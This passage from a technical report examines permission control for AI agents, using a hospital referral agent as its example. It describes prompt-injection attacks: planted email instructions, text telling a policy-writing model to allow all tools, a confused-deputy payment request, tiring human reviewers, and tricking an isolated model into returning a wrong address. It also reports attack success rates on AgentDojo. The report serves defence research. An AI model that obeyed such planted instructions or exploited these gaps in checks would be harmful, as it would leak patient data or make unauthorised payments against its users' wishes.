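Here Π_q(*g*) is the set of candidate plans that reach the goal at a required level of quality *q*, A(π) is the set of permissions plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions in the current grant. If the doctor's grant covers this year's notes and scans, use of the hospital's own systems and one email to the specialist, plan A meets the condition but plan B does not. If several plans meet it, Zhou and Zhang would compare the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each one involves.

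The condition depends heavily on *q*. Suppose the patient had a severe reaction to an anaesthetic eight years ago, recorded only in an old surgical note. A letter based on plan A would read well but could be dangerous. A hospital that wants agents to choose modest plans must first define an adequate letter, for example by requiring a full allergy history. If no plan within the grant can meet that standard, the agent can ask for a specific addition to the grant, offer a less complete letter or ask the doctor to clarify the task.

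Sometimes neither plan is clearly less intrusive. One plan might involve reading a psychiatric note but send nothing outside the hospital except the letter, while another leaves the note unread but sends the scan report to a contractor. Subset comparisons can't rank these plans, and people will disagree about which is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that ToolPrivBench, a test of whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, excludes cases where "the privilege contrast is ambiguous". A hospital can't exclude such cases, so it should either set an order of preference in its policy or show the doctor both options.

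The agent also has to look at some data before it knows which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first. The referral agent could start with a list of the titles and dates of the patient's documents, choose the ones it needs, and ask for more access only if the grant doesn't cover them. A title such as "Psychiatric assessment" still reveals something about the patient, but much less than the note itself.

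### Approvals and fatigue

Every system that lets people widen a grant has to interrupt them. Zhu and colleagues describe four arrangements in products at the end of 2025. When connected to custom tools, Claude asked the user to approve every call. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, asked only before high-risk actions such as network access. ChatGPT and Claude asked for a set of permissions once, when the user connected a service such as Gmail. Some custom agents never asked.

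According to Zhu and colleagues, asking the user about every call often leads to decision fatigue, and people approve requests without considering them. They simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found a confirmation rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. If that is a share of requests, a doctor who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would answer about 4 to 12 prompts. With Progent, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. The two figures can't be compared directly, since one task may involve several updates. Tsai and Bagdasarian hypothesize that policies fitted to the task will cause far less fatigue than general ones.

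None of these figures shows whether people read what they approve. When Shi and colleagues had a person review the initial policy and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to 0%. But they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would always reject a malicious address and never allow unrestricted payments. A tired doctor may not be as careful. The Norwegian staff who clicked an override reason out of habit are better evidence of how real users behave, even though their software didn't involve AI. They were giving a reason for their own access, and a doctor who approves an agent's request knows less about why the access is needed.

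*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* lists among its threats an attacker who deliberately tires reviewers by creating many plausible drafts or confirmation requests until they stop looking closely. The paper recommends limiting the rate of drafts. Refusing doubtful calls before they become drafts would also help, though it would also block some legitimate work.

Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping calls that carry out a single decision. They also want each request to show what extra access it would give and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. For the referral, the doctor could approve the letter and its recipient together, just before the agent sends it. Before then, the agent would interrupt the doctor only if it needed access beyond the grant, with a request such as "open a 2018 psychiatric note to check for past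 medication". The doctor can judge a request that specific in a few seconds, but has no good way to judge one as vague as "allow access to documents?".

The approval should apply only to what the doctor saw. The certificate system enforces this by computing a code from the details of the approved action. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the code no longer matches and the server does not send the letter.

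### When the model gets the permissions wrong

Most of these systems use one language model to restrain another, but the first may be no more reliable than the second. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Conseca, arguing that the design takes the policy writer's safety for granted, which undermines its guarantees. It adds that an agent under an attacker's control could predict the policy and combine several permitted actions into a harmful one.

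Tsai and Bagdasarian guard against manipulation mainly by showing the policy writer only trusted context, so an instruction planted in an email never reaches it. The policy writer also gives a reason for each rule, which people can check before the task or in a later audit. They concede that Conseca judges each action separately, and suggest rules about sequences of actions as future work. This matters for the referral, where the agent may read the patient's file and may email the specialist. A hijacked agent could paste the whole file into the letter without breaking either rule. Systems that track data after the agent has read it, such as CaMeL and Fides, are better able to stop this.

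Progent's policy writer reads untrusted material, so its designers rely instead on a check for policy changes that would expand the agent's permissions. They also attacked the policy writer directly, for instance by planting text that told it to allow all tools. These attacks raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every expansion was approved automatically. The tests covered three kinds of attack on one set of benchmarks, so other attacks might succeed more often.

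Ordinary mistakes may be the bigger problem. In the certificate study, three models each interpreted 55 requests. They identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right records in only 18% to 58%. One model marked 86% of high-risk requests as suitable for immediate execution, a label the server is designed to override. Of the 40 unsafe drafts in the main test, 24 got through because the certificate's limits on the amount or the records were missing or weak. A reanalysis found that stricter checks would have stopped all 40, but would also have cut the number of legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. Those checks were designed after the failures were known, so results on new tasks would probably be worse.

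MiniScope uses an optimiser instead of a language model to choose permissions, and the optimiser chooses more reliably than the models did. But the plan still comes from the agent, which Zhu and colleagues treat as untrusted. If a planted instruction adds "forward the file" to the plan, MiniScope will compute exactly which permissions that step requires and prompt the user for any that are missing.

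Organisations could use fixed rules instead of deriving a policy from each task. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules such as a maximum payment or a list of approved websites. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. However, Uchibeke works for the company behind the system, and stopping every attack is easy if the policy can also block useful work. Conseca's restrictive baseline also blocked the planted email, but the agent completed no tasks under it. Fixed rules also can't limit an agent to one patient's file, because the same agent will need a different patient's file an hour later. They work well as outer limits, with narrower limits set by the task.

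Software can get much of what it needs from the task without a language model to interpret it. When the doctor clicks "refer this patient" and picks a specialist from the directory, the software already has the patient number and the address in separate fields. The certificate design accepts limits based on this kind of application data. In its tests, a combination of written rules and information from the application identified the right records in 99% of 176 invented tasks, though the same researchers wrote both the tasks and the rules. The model would then only have to judge which of the patient's documents the letter needs. If it chose badly, the agent might read too much of one patient's file, but it could still send email only to the specialist the doctor picked.

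## Passing limited authority to tools and other agents

When the doctor clicks "refer this patient", the hospital's records software correctly limits the referral to one patient and one specialist. But other programs carry out much of the referral. A records server releases the documents, a mail server sends the letter, and the referral agent may use a second agent to summarise a long scan report. Passing authority along such a chain is called delegation. Each program must receive the doctor's limits in a form it can enforce, and those limits can be lost at any step.

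### The agent's own identity

The quickest way to give an agent a doctor's access is to give it the doctor's password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says this has quickly become common. The access log then can't be used to tell the doctor and the agent apart, which matters most in fields such as health care and finance, where an organisation may have to prove who did what. The post recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

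Many developers instead give the agent an API key, a fixed secret that lets anyone who holds it use a service. A key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives broad access. According to NIST, people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent or an intruder could find them.

Surapani and colleagues recommend separating proof of identity from authority to act. The agent starts with a credential that proves which program it is but doesn't give it access to any records. It gets authority only after it proposes a specific call and the system checks the user, the policy and the call itself. A thief who copied the starting credential would still have to pass those checks.

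The hospital also has to keep track of the agent's tools. If it approves an agent to read calendars and someone later connects that agent to email, the agent can do much more without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues would require a new approval for the added connection. They also suggest keeping "suspended" and "retired" separate from deletion, so that a hospital can stop an agent and keep the records it needs for an investigation. Registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration, because staff will run unregistered agents on borrowed keys if the process takes too long.

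### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public MCP repositories. MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, the standard MiniScope also works with. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes MCP's 28 July 2026 revision as current in September.

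In the referral, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's application contacts the mail server, which tells it where to find the authorisation server, the system that handles logins and permissions.
2. The application identifies itself to the authorisation server.
3. The doctor logs in there and agrees to the scopes that the application has requested, such as sending email.
4. The authorisation server issues an access token, a short-lived credential that works only at this mail server.
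5. The application attaches the token to each call, and the mail server checks it.

The application never gets the doctor's password. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires servers to publish the information used in the first step. For the second step, it now recommends that applications identify themselves with a published document and keeps the older method of registering on the spot only for compatibility.

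According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the July revision also requires an application to check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply includes that information. It reinforces the rule that an application's credentials belong to the authorisation server that issued them. These checks make it harder for a malicious server to trick an application into handing over credentials meant for another server.

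None of this determines which emails the agent may send. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, points out that MCP's authorisation layer doesn't set rules for individual tools or their arguments. That layer also covers only servers the agent reaches over HTTP, the web's main protocol. The mail server, or the software that runs the agent, has to check the recipient separately.

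Stronger tokens don't remove that need. Anyone who steals an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. A standard called DPoP can prevent this by tying the token to a secret key and requiring the application to prove with each request that it holds the key. But the proof covers only the type of request and the web address it goes to, not the body of the request, which may contain the email's recipient. DPoP therefore doesn't stop the agent from writing to the wrong person.

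### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Suppose the referral agent delegates summarising the scan report to the second agent. If it passes on its own token for the records server, the second agent can read everything the referral agent can, though it needs a token for only that one document.

In OAuth token exchange, the agent trades its token for another at the authorisation server. The new token can have a narrower scope and can record both the agent now acting and those that acted before it. However, Silverlock notes that the server's policy determines what it issues, so the exchange guarantees a narrower token only if the hospital has configured the server to require one.

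With tokens called macaroons, the agent can add restrictions itself, and later holders can't remove them. The records server starts with a secret key *k* and a function H that combines a key with some text to produce a code. Anyone can compute H forwards, but working backwards from the code to the key is practically impossible. The server and the agent build up the token like this:

s₀ = H(*k*, "read the records of patient 4417")

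s₁ = H(s₀, "only the scan report")

s₂ = H(s₁, "only until 10:35")

The server computes s₀ and gives it to the referral agent with the text of the permission. The referral agent adds two restrictions, computes s₂, and passes the text and s₂, but not the earlier codes, to the summarising agent. The summarising agent can add another restriction by computing s₃. It would need s₁ to remove the time limit, and it can't work out s₁ from s₂. When the token comes back, the server uses *k* to recompute the chain and rejects the token if the codes don't match.

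Surapani and colleagues add that a restriction works only if the server that checks it can interpret it. A records server can easily check a document number or a time, but it couldn't interpret "only what the referral needs." The hospital also depends on the agent to narrow the token, and a careless or hijacked referral agent could pass on its original token with no added restrictions.

Newer proposals tie each token to a particular call and include evidence of how each holder got its authority. Surapani and colleagues describe these proposals as early and dependent on adoption by tool servers.

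Silverlock would set an upper limit before the agent starts. The hospital would define a template for referrals and calculate the limit for each task:

limit = referral template ∩ doctor's authority ∩ agent's authority

The ∩ means that the task gets only the permissions found in all three. Whoever controls the records can set policies that reduce these permissions further. If the template allows psychiatric notes but this doctor can't read them, the agent can't either. The agent can lose permissions during the task but can't gain any, so wider access requires a newly authorised task. This is stricter than Progent, which lets a person approve an expansion during the task. It would frustrate a doctor whose patient turned out to have an unusual history.

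### How limits get lost in translation

Every program in the chain can do its job correctly and still let the agent exceed its grant. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice:

| Stage | What it permits |
|---|---|
| User's grant | Send summary S to Alice |
| Written policy | Send an email, if the content is S and the recipient is Alice |
| Token | Send email |
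| Mail server's check | Send any email to anyone |

The mistake happened when the system turned the written policy into a token that had no fields for limiting the recipient or the document. The policy itself is correct, and so is the mail server's decision to accept the token. Checking more carefully that the token is genuine won't restore the missing limits.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

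α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of tokens and rules that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls would let the agent do. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect the controls allow. In the example, the policy permits only sending S to Alice, but the token also allows the agent to send S to Bob. The condition therefore fails, even if the agent never writes to Bob.

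Software can check the condition if three things are true. First, the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects use a language simple enough for a program to settle every question about them, such as a finite list of permitted values. Second, the descriptions include every possible effect. For instance, if "cardiology@" is a mailing list, the description of an email sent to it has to include everyone on the list. Third, the agent can act only through the controlled tools and can't, for example, open its own internet connection. For rules about order or running totals, the program has to compare whole sequences of actions.

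A mail server that refuses every email satisfies the condition, so a hospital also has to measure how much legitimate work its controls block. The condition can't enforce a purpose directly either, because "for treatment" describes why someone sends a letter, and the mail server can check only the letter and the address. Someone has to specify which patients, documents and recipients the purpose covers before software can check it.

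Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" to describe what tools can do. A contract would list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it, and what the tool may change. Omitting an effect could hide a leak, and listing one the tool can't produce could block permitted work. Contracts also go out of date. The mail tool could start copying messages to an outside spam filter without any change to its name or arguments, and the hospital would then be disclosing patient data to another company.

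Some products can already preserve limits on arguments. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from the login company Auth0, describes a customer-support agent that has permission to make small refunds. The billing system's only suitable scope is "billing:write", which would also let the agent refund $10,000. Auth0 solves this by storing a $50 limit with the agent's permission. If the agent tries to refund $75, the system refuses and asks a person for approval. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can put the exact amount and customer into the approval, and the agent gets a token for that refund alone.

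The hospital could do the same with the specialist's address and a code computed from the finished letter. If its mail server can't check those details, a separate gateway could hold the mail credential and send only the matching letter. The hospital would have to place this gateway carefully. Surapani and colleagues find that checks near the agent have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks near the data, which often receive only a credential.

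### The confused deputy

Authority can also leak when a program with wide rights acts for someone who lacks them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that a user has asked to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

1. The agent reads an email containing text that asks for a payment.
2. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the limit that the task only involves reading.
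3. The finance agent sends the payment request with its own valid credential.
4. The payment service recognises the finance agent and pays.

The sender of the email had no right to make a payment, and neither did anyone working on the summary. The payment service checked who was calling, but it had no information about who had asked for the payment. If the first agent had passed on a read-only token and the finance agent had been unable to use any other, the payment would have failed.

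This problem existed in ordinary software long before language models, but prompt injection makes it worse. Authority may also be spread over several agents, none of which has full information.

The hospital could create the same problem by letting its summarising agent read every scan so that any department can use the agent. A billing agent that isn't allowed to see scans could then request a summary of one. Checking only that the billing agent may contact the summarising agent wouldn't prevent this. The summarising agent should use the rights of whoever made the request, which in the referral come from the doctor.

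Under a stricter design called object-capability security, a program has no general rights and can use only the specific permissions it has been given. The finance agent would have received no permission to pay and couldn't have borrowed one from elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this design all the way from the user to the tool. The design also wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs.

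### Shared limits and repeated attempts

Some limits apply to the task as a whole. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both respect their own limit, but together they can buy two items. Narrowing the tokens doesn't prevent this, because each token can be correctly limited to one item.

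The system needs a shared record of how much of the limit is left, and it must check and update that record in one indivisible step:

| Event | Separate limits | Shared limit, checked and updated separately | Shared limit, reserved in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A makes a request | Allowed | Finds 1 item left | Finds 1 item left and reserves it |
| Agent B makes a request | Allowed | Also finds 1 left, since A hasn't updated the record | Finds 0 left and stops |
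| Items bought | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The rule is that a new request goes ahead only if

items bought + items reserved + items requested ≤ limit

If A's purchase definitely fails, the system can release the reservation and let B buy the item.

A often won't know whether its purchase failed. If the shop doesn't reply within, say, 30 seconds, it may never have received the order, or it may have filled the order but the reply was lost. If A tries again, it may buy a second item. Online services usually deal with this by giving each operation an identifier that stays the same when the program retries, so the service can recognise the repeated order and avoid filling it twice.

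Zhou and Zhang point out that this works less well for agents, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the order or go to a different shop, and the new request would have a new identifier. In the referral, an agent that gets no reply from the mail server might send the letter through a hospital messaging service instead, and the specialist's clinic could book two appointments. The hospital could prevent this by attaching the reservation to the referral order itself, so that any tool that sends the letter would have to claim the same single reservation.

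While the outcome of the original request is unknown, the item or letter has to stay reserved. The system should check the request's status with the service before it lets another agent use the allowance.

### Combinations of permitted calls

Conseca and other systems that judge each tool call separately can miss a harmful combination of calls, such as opening a confidential file and then sending an email. They can also miss the harm when an agent combines facts that are harmless on their own. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, emails and contacts could work out a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone.

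One solution is to check each new call against the history of earlier ones. A rule might block email to outside addresses once the agent has opened a psychiatric note. This check resembles the audit rule that evaluates a batch of queries together, but it blocks the last call before it runs.

Researchers have built several versions. Among those that Zhou and Zhang survey, SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of interactions between agents, and VIGIL checks the order of tool calls and how values pass between them. A third, Bounded Agents, keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one request at a time. If two agents make requests at once, each request may look safe against a history that doesn't yet include the other. All these systems can check only the calls they observe.

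Silverlock's design includes a simpler mechanism called a trust ratchet, which removes permissions after certain events. In its example, an agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with a company's ledgers, and posts a summary to the finance team. Once the agent reads protected data, it can no longer contact the processor or a support service, but it can still post the summary. The system withholds the protected data until every enforcement point confirms the new restrictions, so the agent doesn't get the data if one of them fails to respond.

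For the referral, the agent could look up the specialist and check the clinic's website before opening the patient's file. Once it had opened the file, it could contact only the specialist. This rule would be easy to understand and test, but it would block harmless requests, such as looking up an unfamiliar abbreviation online while reading the file. Silverlock concedes that the ratchet doesn't prove the remaining outputs are safe. The agent could still put the wrong details in the letter, and only a check on the data itself could catch that.

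### What revoking access can stop

Suppose the patient objects to the referral and the doctor withdraws the agent's authority. What this achieves depends on how far the agent has got:

| Stage | Effect of withdrawing access |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't opened the records | It can't open them |
| The agent has read them | It can't read more, but it may still have copies, notes or a draft |
| The agent has submitted the letter to the mail server | The letter may still go out unless the mail server cancels it |
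| The specialist has received the letter | The hospital can only ask the specialist to delete it |

If the mail server hasn't confirmed delivery, withdrawing the agent's access prevents it from trying again, but the doctor still won't know whether the letter went out. The hospital has to check the mail server to find out.

Withdrawal may also not take effect immediately. Auth0's service stops issuing new tokens as soon as someone revokes a connection, but a tool that doesn't check for revocation will accept tokens issued earlier until they expire. A five-minute token limits that delay to five minutes. Even a short-lived token can outlast the agent's task, so Surapani and colleagues suggest ending authority when the task ends and checking it again at certain points in long tasks.

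Delegation makes revocation harder. If the doctor cancels the referral, the summarising agent should lose access to this patient's scan but keep working for other doctors. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, handles this by recording who authorised whom. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. Each chain therefore has to cover only its own task, or another doctor's request could keep this patient's scan open after the referral is cancelled. Organisations have no settled way to tell each other that someone has withdrawn a permission.

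### Standards work in late 2026

NIST is trying to build guidance for agents from existing identity standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how those standards could apply to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November talk by one of the paper's co-authors.

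The demonstration project is still at the planning stage. By mid-November, NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, had posted a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and was inviting more on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI". NIST has also started a series of posts on the subject. The August post was the first, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

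Guidance on tokens is more developed. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines, from NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens. A hospital could use the same advice to protect its agents' tokens from theft, but it would still have to define what each token allows.

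Several technical standards could help with that. The August post recommends Rich Authorization Requests for detailed permissions and points to AuthZEN, which gives programs a common way to request decisions from a separate policy system. It also mentions transaction tokens, which carry information about a request through a chain of services. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a May draft from the internet standards body IETF, finds that the existing format doesn't give services enough information about the agents in the chain. It proposes a field for this information, but services don't have to adopt it.

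The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that people and agents expect more detailed control than current identity systems provide. Surapani and colleagues note that the industry has no widely adopted vocabulary for describing the purpose a person approved in a form that servers can enforce. Better tokens alone won't supply one. A hospital can define "referral" the same way across its own records server, mail server and agents, but the specialist's clinic would have to adopt that definition before its software could apply the doctor's limits to the referral letter.

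## Controlling data after it has been read

Purpose checks, tool rules and limited tokens don't control what the referral agent does with a scan report after reading it. The agent might quote the report in the letter, pass it to another program or keep notes for a later task.

### Attached policies and usage control

Researchers were working on this problem for ordinary software in the early 2000s. One approach, called "sticky policies", attaches the rules to the data. The hospital encrypts the scan report and sends it with conditions such as "treatment only, delete after a year". The specialist's software has to accept the conditions before a key server lets it decrypt the report. Unlike a database label, the conditions travel between organisations. After decryption, though, the hospital depends on the specialist's software to enforce them.

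Usage control keeps checking whether access is allowed while someone uses the data. Ordinary access control checks only once, such as when a doctor opens a patient's record. A usage-control system can also close the record when the doctor's shift ends, or require the doctor's software to delete its copy after 30 days. Usage control works only inside software that enforces its rules.

Both approaches protect the document the hospital released, but they are weaker once someone writes a new document from it. A letter that mentions a 2 cm mass discloses the most sensitive fact in the scan report without copying the report. Information-flow control deals with this by applying the sources' restrictions to any data derived from them. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976.

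### Policy Zones

Meta uses information-flow control to enforce purpose limits on its users' data, through a system called Policy Zones. The published descriptions, which come from Meta's own engineers, give figures for the system's size but not for how often it mislabels data or blocks legitimate work.

Meta previously relied on checks at single points, such as an "if" statement in a program or a list of who may open a dataset. Engineers had to keep auditing the code to make sure the checks still worked. The access lists also required a separate dataset for each purpose, although many of Meta's programs handle data for several purposes at once. Lineage records, which map how datasets feed into one another, showed where data had gone. But they couldn't stop a transfer as it happened, and engineers still had to audit many datasets one by one. Meta says this was workable on a small scale, but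 its data warehouse now has millions of datasets and tens of millions of data flows a day.

With Policy Zones, engineers label data by what it is, as LinkedIn does, and a central configuration lists the purposes that each kind of data may serve. Anything derived from labelled data must have restrictions at least as strict as those of its source.

Meta illustrates the version for ordinary programs with a playful rule that lets them use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread.

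1. A web request loads data from the banana database. The system reports a violation, because it doesn't know the purpose of the request.
2. An engineer gives the request the banana label, which creates a "zone". The zone includes every function that the request calls, directly or through other functions.
3. The system checks where the request sends data and reports two unlabelled logs.
4. The engineer labels one log and stops the request from writing banana data to the other.
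5. The engineer switches the zone from logging mode, which only reports violations, to enforcement. If a programmer later adds a write to somewhere outside the zone, the system blocks it.

Batch jobs, which process whole tables, mostly use SQL. A query names the tables it reads and writes, so software can work out where data will flow before any of it moves. In an example from Meta, a daily query reads data about messages and writes each user's message count to a new table. A policy service checks the query's purpose and whether the new table has the messaging label. If both checks pass, it issues a signed token, which the warehouse checks before releasing the data. If the label is missing, the system may add it automatically when the intention is clear, or ask the engineer.

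When the system reports a violation, the engineer can label the destination if the use is allowed, or block the flow if it isn't. The engineer can also reclassify the flow, which stops the label from spreading further. Without reclassification, a query that used messaging data only incidentally would pass the label to its output and then to everything computed from that output, a problem engineers call label creep. Meta has separate reclassification rules for each label. The rules may allow reclassification on the basis of a human expert's review or a technique such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. A wrong reclassification would do a lot of damage because it removes the protection from all later uses of the output.

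*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three early designs that Meta had to rework: passing policies automatically from service to service, using a single policy for every privacy requirement, and checking all access to data stores at one point. Meta also tried a policy language that could express complicated rules, but engineers struggled to understand why it had blocked a data flow. The company replaced it with simple labels and now handles most exceptions through reclassification. This makes everyday rules easier to follow, but the system depends more on reclassification, which *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) still lists among the main challenges.

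The checks also used far too much computing power until engineers made them ten times more efficient. Implementing one requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, so a hospital would probably have to buy a system like this from its software supplier.

Meta still has trouble tracking data through custom non-SQL code, and for some of that code it has gone back to keeping datasets apart. Tracking data through a language model is even harder.

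### Why labels spread through a language model

When a query copies a column, software can trace each value in the output to its source. A language model, however, produces each word from all the text in its context, including the instruction, the documents and the results of earlier tool calls, so a psychiatric note could influence a sentence that never mentions it. The cautious solution is to give every output the combined restrictions of everything in the context.

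Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how to combine the labels. The authors work at Microsoft, and their system, Fides, uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Text derived from two documents, x and y, is trusted only if both documents are trusted, and its permitted readers are

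readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

which means the people who may read both.

Suppose the referring doctor and the specialist may read the scan report, but only the doctor and a psychiatrist may read the psychiatric note. If the model has both documents in its context, only the doctor may read what it writes, so the agent can't send the letter to the specialist, even if the letter includes nothing from the note.

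Fides accepts any labels that combine consistently in this way, so a hospital could also label data by purpose. If the scan report could be used for treatment or research but the psychiatric note only for treatment, a letter based on both could be used only for treatment. The database's purpose labels would then also apply to text the agent writes, although Costa and colleagues tested only labels for trust and permitted readers.

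Untrusted text can stop an agent from finishing its task. When an ordinary agent reads one letter from outside the hospital, its whole context becomes untrusted. A policy that requires important actions to come from decisions based on trusted data will then block the agent from sending email or booking appointments for the rest of the task.

Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which documents influenced an answer and has the model rewrite the answer using only those, so the new answer needs only their labels. If a letter written without the psychiatric note is just as good, the agent can send that one. This requires an extra run of the model, but it is safer than keeping the original letter and deleting labels that seem irrelevant, since deleting the wrong label would release restricted data.

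### Separating planning from data

CaMeL and Fides both keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. They build on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models. A planning model sees the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while an isolated model reads the documents but has no tools.

In CaMeL, which comes from Google DeepMind, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before it has seen any data. For the referral, the program might look like this:

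```
file = read_documents(patient=4417)
letter = ask_isolated_model("Write a referral letter", file)
send_email(to=specialist, body=letter)
```

A planted instruction in the file can't add a fourth line, because the planning model never reads the file. It can still change the values the program uses. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the isolated model finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and the program then sends him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel could trick the isolated model into returning a different address.

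CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, which carries it out line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. A policy could, for example, block a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

Because a CaMeL plan is written in advance, a tool built by Nikolaou and colleagues can examine every path the plan could take before any of it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the tool shows the planning model where, and the model revises the plan. A hospital could use this to make sure that no path sends an email unless the doctor has approved the letter.

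CaMeL's plan can include branches, and the data can determine which branch runs, but the data can't add new steps. Like Conseca, CaMeL therefore can't plan properly for a request like "do whatever the specialist's letter asks". Fides is more flexible because its planning model chooses one step at a time. Fides hides a result from the model only if showing it would add restrictions to the context. The model can open a hidden result if it needs to, but it may then lose permission for later actions.

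### The referral letter in Fides

Suppose the hospital trusts its own clinic notes but not documents from outside. If the agent uses one clinic note and an outside scan report, Fides would handle the letter like this:

| Step | What the planning model sees | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor gives the task | The request, with the patient number and the specialist's address | Trusted, no limit on readers |
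| The agent fetches the two documents | Two placeholder names | Note trusted, report untrusted; the doctor and the specialist may read both |
| The isolated model writes the letter | A third placeholder name | Untrusted; the doctor and the specialist may read it |
| The agent asks to send the letter | Confirmation that it went | Fides allows the email |

Fides allows the email because the decision to send it and the address both came from the doctor's request, and because the specialist may read both sources. The policy can accept an untrusted letter as long as the recipient is trusted.

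If the scan report contains a planted instruction to copy the file to another address, only the isolated model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The instruction could still spoil the letter. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. So the doctor still has to read the letter before it goes out.

If the agent also gives the isolated model the psychiatric note, the doctor becomes the letter's only permitted reader, and Fides can block the email. But the hospital can also set Fides to accept any disclosure that follows from a trusted request, on the assumption that the user intended it. A doctor who asks for a referral letter may not have agreed to disclose the psychiatric note, so the hospital should enforce the limit on readers as well.

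Sometimes the agent has to learn something from a document before it can continue, such as whether the scan calls for an urgent appointment. In Fides, it can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question and open only the answer. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let it determine whether the appointment is routine or urgent, but not whether data is released.

### The cost in completed tasks

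Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The paper that introduced it, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 ordinary tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed programs judge the outcome by checking, for instance, whether an email was sent or money was moved.

Costa and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks off, and none against Fides with the checks on. These figures leave out a few cases that the benchmark scored as successes but they judged harmless. They also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a hospital can't know in advance which fields an attacker will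 choose.

The checks reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 42% when the ordinary agent had to pass the checks. Fides reached 50%, so hiding untrusted text recovered only about a fifth of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

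Some tasks fail because they require behavior the policy is meant to stop. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. *SPA* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a later system, in which flow control reduced successful attacks from four to none in 949 runs but also cut task completion from 53% to 29%. The system rejected many plans because they used untrusted data where a tool required trusted data.

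Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policies off and 18 with them on. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but nearly half of the attacked runs didn't finish.

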